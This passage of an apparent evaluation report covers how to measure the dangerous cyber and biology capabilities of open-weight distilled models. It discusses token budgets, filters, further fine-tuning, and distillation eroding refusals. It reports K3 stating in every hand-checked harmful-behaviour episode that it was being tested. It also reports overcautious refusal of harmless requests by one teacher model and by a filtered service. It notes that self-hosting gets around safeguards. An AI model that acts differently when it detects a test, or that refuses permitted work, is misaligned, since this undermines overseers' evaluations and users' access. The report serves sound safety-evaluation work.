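Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, and even small omissions can matter. CAISI ran its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 with a prompt supplied by Z.ai. The prompt asked only for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence score, yet scores were 5–10% lower without it. On one contest, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% with the prompt, and a drop of that size would have meant three to five times as many wrong answers. The prompt contained no mathematics, so the lower scores would have understated the model's skill.

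Nobody knows whether better prompts would have helped as much in UK AISI's cyber comparison. UK AISI says the comparison probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly.

Limits on computing can hide much more capability. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) raised the limit for each cyber task from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours of skilled human work to 14. Long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first. No model finished the 32-step network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

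UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) describes how the token budget could affect a decision about risk. A model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. In the paper's tests, success rates rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the budget, which would be 5.4 percentage points in this example. If the threshold for concern were a 20% success rate, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens, and an evaluator who stopped at 2 million would wrongly report that the model was well below the threshold.

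UK AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on simulated attacks by up to 59%. This required no particular technical skill from the operator, so an attacker without special expertise could benefit too. More computing helps most where a model can check its own work, as in programming and hacking. On HealthBench, a medical test, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

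Low token limits distort estimates of a model's ability more than estimates of its lag behind closed models. In UK AISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 and V4 matched the same closed models at either limit, presumably because all of them improved with more tokens. A test with a low limit can therefore give the right lag and still badly understate what every model in it can do.

Filters can also hide a model's ability. On Agarwal's biology test, Anthropic's filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model answered 65.1% of the others correctly, so its overall score of 26.4%, little better than guessing among four options, reflects the filter more than the model's knowledge.

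### Changes after release

Even a thorough test on release day gives only a lower limit on what an open-weight model can do later. Anyone with enough computing power can train it further, and better software or cheaper tokens can improve its results without changing the weights.

K3.1 Pro shows how much more a model's base can be trained to do. Andreas Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes it as K3's base with different later training, including far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot announced it about three months after K3, so a test of K3 in July could not have measured what the same base could do by October. Most outsiders couldn't match Moonshot's training, but they may need much less to improve a single skill.

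Some skills may also be present but suppressed. When small student models lost mathematical ability after learning another model's style, a little training on their own earlier answers usually restored most of it. If a dangerous skill were suppressed in the same way, the released model would fail a test that a lightly retrained copy would pass. Similarly, Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but the effect on the released model does not show how well that reduction would survive further training.

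### Whether students copy caution

Controlled experiments suggest that students don't learn caution along with skill by default, so a capable student may not refuse dangerous requests as often as its teacher does. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) trained three small chat models on harmless everyday instructions. These students and their teachers, which were larger models from the same families, already had safety training. The table shows how often each student complied with the harmful requests in the HarmBench test.

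| Student | Before training | After fine-tuning without a teacher | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Every student became less cautious, but copying a teacher was not the only cause. Fine-tuning on the same instructions without a teacher accounted for part of the loss of caution in two students and all of it in Qwen. On another set of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench, distillation reduced the caution of both Gemma and Qwen slightly less than fine-tuning did. The format of the training text also mattered. Distillation raised Qwen's HarmBench figure by 13.1 points when the text included the special markers that structure a chat, but by only 0.1 points when Budathoki and colleagues left them out.

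*DART* (2026) reports a similar result in a study of when models should treat demographic groups differently. The student learned to reason about the question but did not learn the constraints that kept its teacher's answers safe. The researchers suggest that distillation passes on explicit knowledge of a task more readily than implicit limits on behaviour. That would make sense if few of the training prompts gave the teacher a reason to refuse.

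Deliberate attempts to train students to copy a teacher's caution have had mixed results. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), training meant to make students safer made them less safe. One suggested reason is that distillation amplified small flaws in the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports more success. Its teacher was so cautious that it refused almost all of 805 harmless requests, but the student became safer without learning to do the same.

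Released imitator models refuse some risky requests and comply with others. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused any of ten multi-step exploit development tasks that were not openly malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. K3's safeguards also did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or attacks on simulated networks.

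These results don't cleanly compare how much caution each model learned, because CAISI tested the American models with the separate filters their developers run around them and GLM-5.2 without any. A student trained on a teacher's answers can't copy a filter that sits outside the teacher. Developers may also decide to allow exploit work because defenders need it.

Agarwal's audit of K3 shows how much a filter can change the result. Through Moonshot's own service, which applies a filter, K3 appeared to refuse 70% of harmless requests and 98% of unsafe ones. When another company hosted the weights without the filter, K3 refused 4% of harmless requests and 86.5% of unsafe ones. Agarwal had also switched off K3's reasoning in the second test, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. In separate tests of harmful behaviour, Agarwal checked 100 episodes by hand, and in all of them K3's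 output stated explicitly that it was in a test. Its behaviour in those tests may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

Refusals are weak protection for open-weight models because, as CAISI notes, people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. Evaluators should therefore report a model's refusals separately from its abilities and should not count a refusal as evidence that it lacks a skill.

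### A testing procedure

The first two steps below mainly keep evaluators from overestimating an imitator because of its headline scores, and most of the others keep them from underestimating it.

| Step | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test the dangerous skill directly | Guessing the skill from general scores | Experts must build tests for each subject |
| Use private tasks | Contamination and training aimed at the test | Outsiders cannot check the tasks |
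| Include long tasks | Assuming that success on short tasks carries over | Tasks are few and expensive, so results are noisy |
| Make several attempts | Missing a skill that works only sometimes | Cost rises with every attempt |
| Check the hosting | Faults or filters that lower scores | Very large models need a lot of hardware |
| State the token budget and test larger ones | Stopping a model before it can finish | Each further gain needs many more tokens |
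| Train a copy further before testing | Missing suppressed or easily improved skills | Needs expertise, and the copy may be more dangerous |
| Test an undistilled model with similar headline scores | Blaming distillation for a weakness that other models share | Suitable models are scarce |

Hosting is worth checking first, because a fault there affects every later result. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in the compressed form that Z.ai appears to offer users, and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and the 2026 AIME. A good check would also include a long task.

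Evaluators should choose the number of attempts based on the lowest success rate that would concern them. If a model completes an attack 10% of the time, as K3 did in its ten runs, an evaluator has a 59% chance of seeing no successes in five attempts. It takes 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At the $46 that UK AISI estimates for a long run with GLM-5.2, 29 attempts would cost about $1,300, which is little compared with the cost of building the simulation.

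Larger token budgets are affordable for shorter tasks. In UK AISI's March tests, a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average price, five attempts at each of its 70 narrow tasks would cost about $3,500. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by finding the point at which more computing no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. If the score is still rising when the test stops, the evaluator should report that score as a lower limit.

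Another way to choose a budget is to calculate the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Irregular proposed this measure. The cost per success is high when the budget is too small for any run to finish, falls as more runs succeed, and rises again when extra tokens only prolong attempts that fail anyway. Its lowest point is roughly what a success would cost an attacker, which is often more relevant to risk than a success rate.

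Further training is the step evaluators are most likely to leave out. CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 without its built-in safeguards, so its results describe the model as released. An evaluator could give a copy a modest amount of training in the relevant subject, using about as much computing power as a plausible attacker could afford, and repeat the tests. The copy would need strict security. If its results did not improve, someone with more money or a better method might still be able to improve them.

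Comparing the distilled model with an undistilled one tests the matched-score claim, which is about the cause of a weakness. A model's ability to carry out an attack does not depend on how it learned to, so an evaluator short of money should drop this comparison first.
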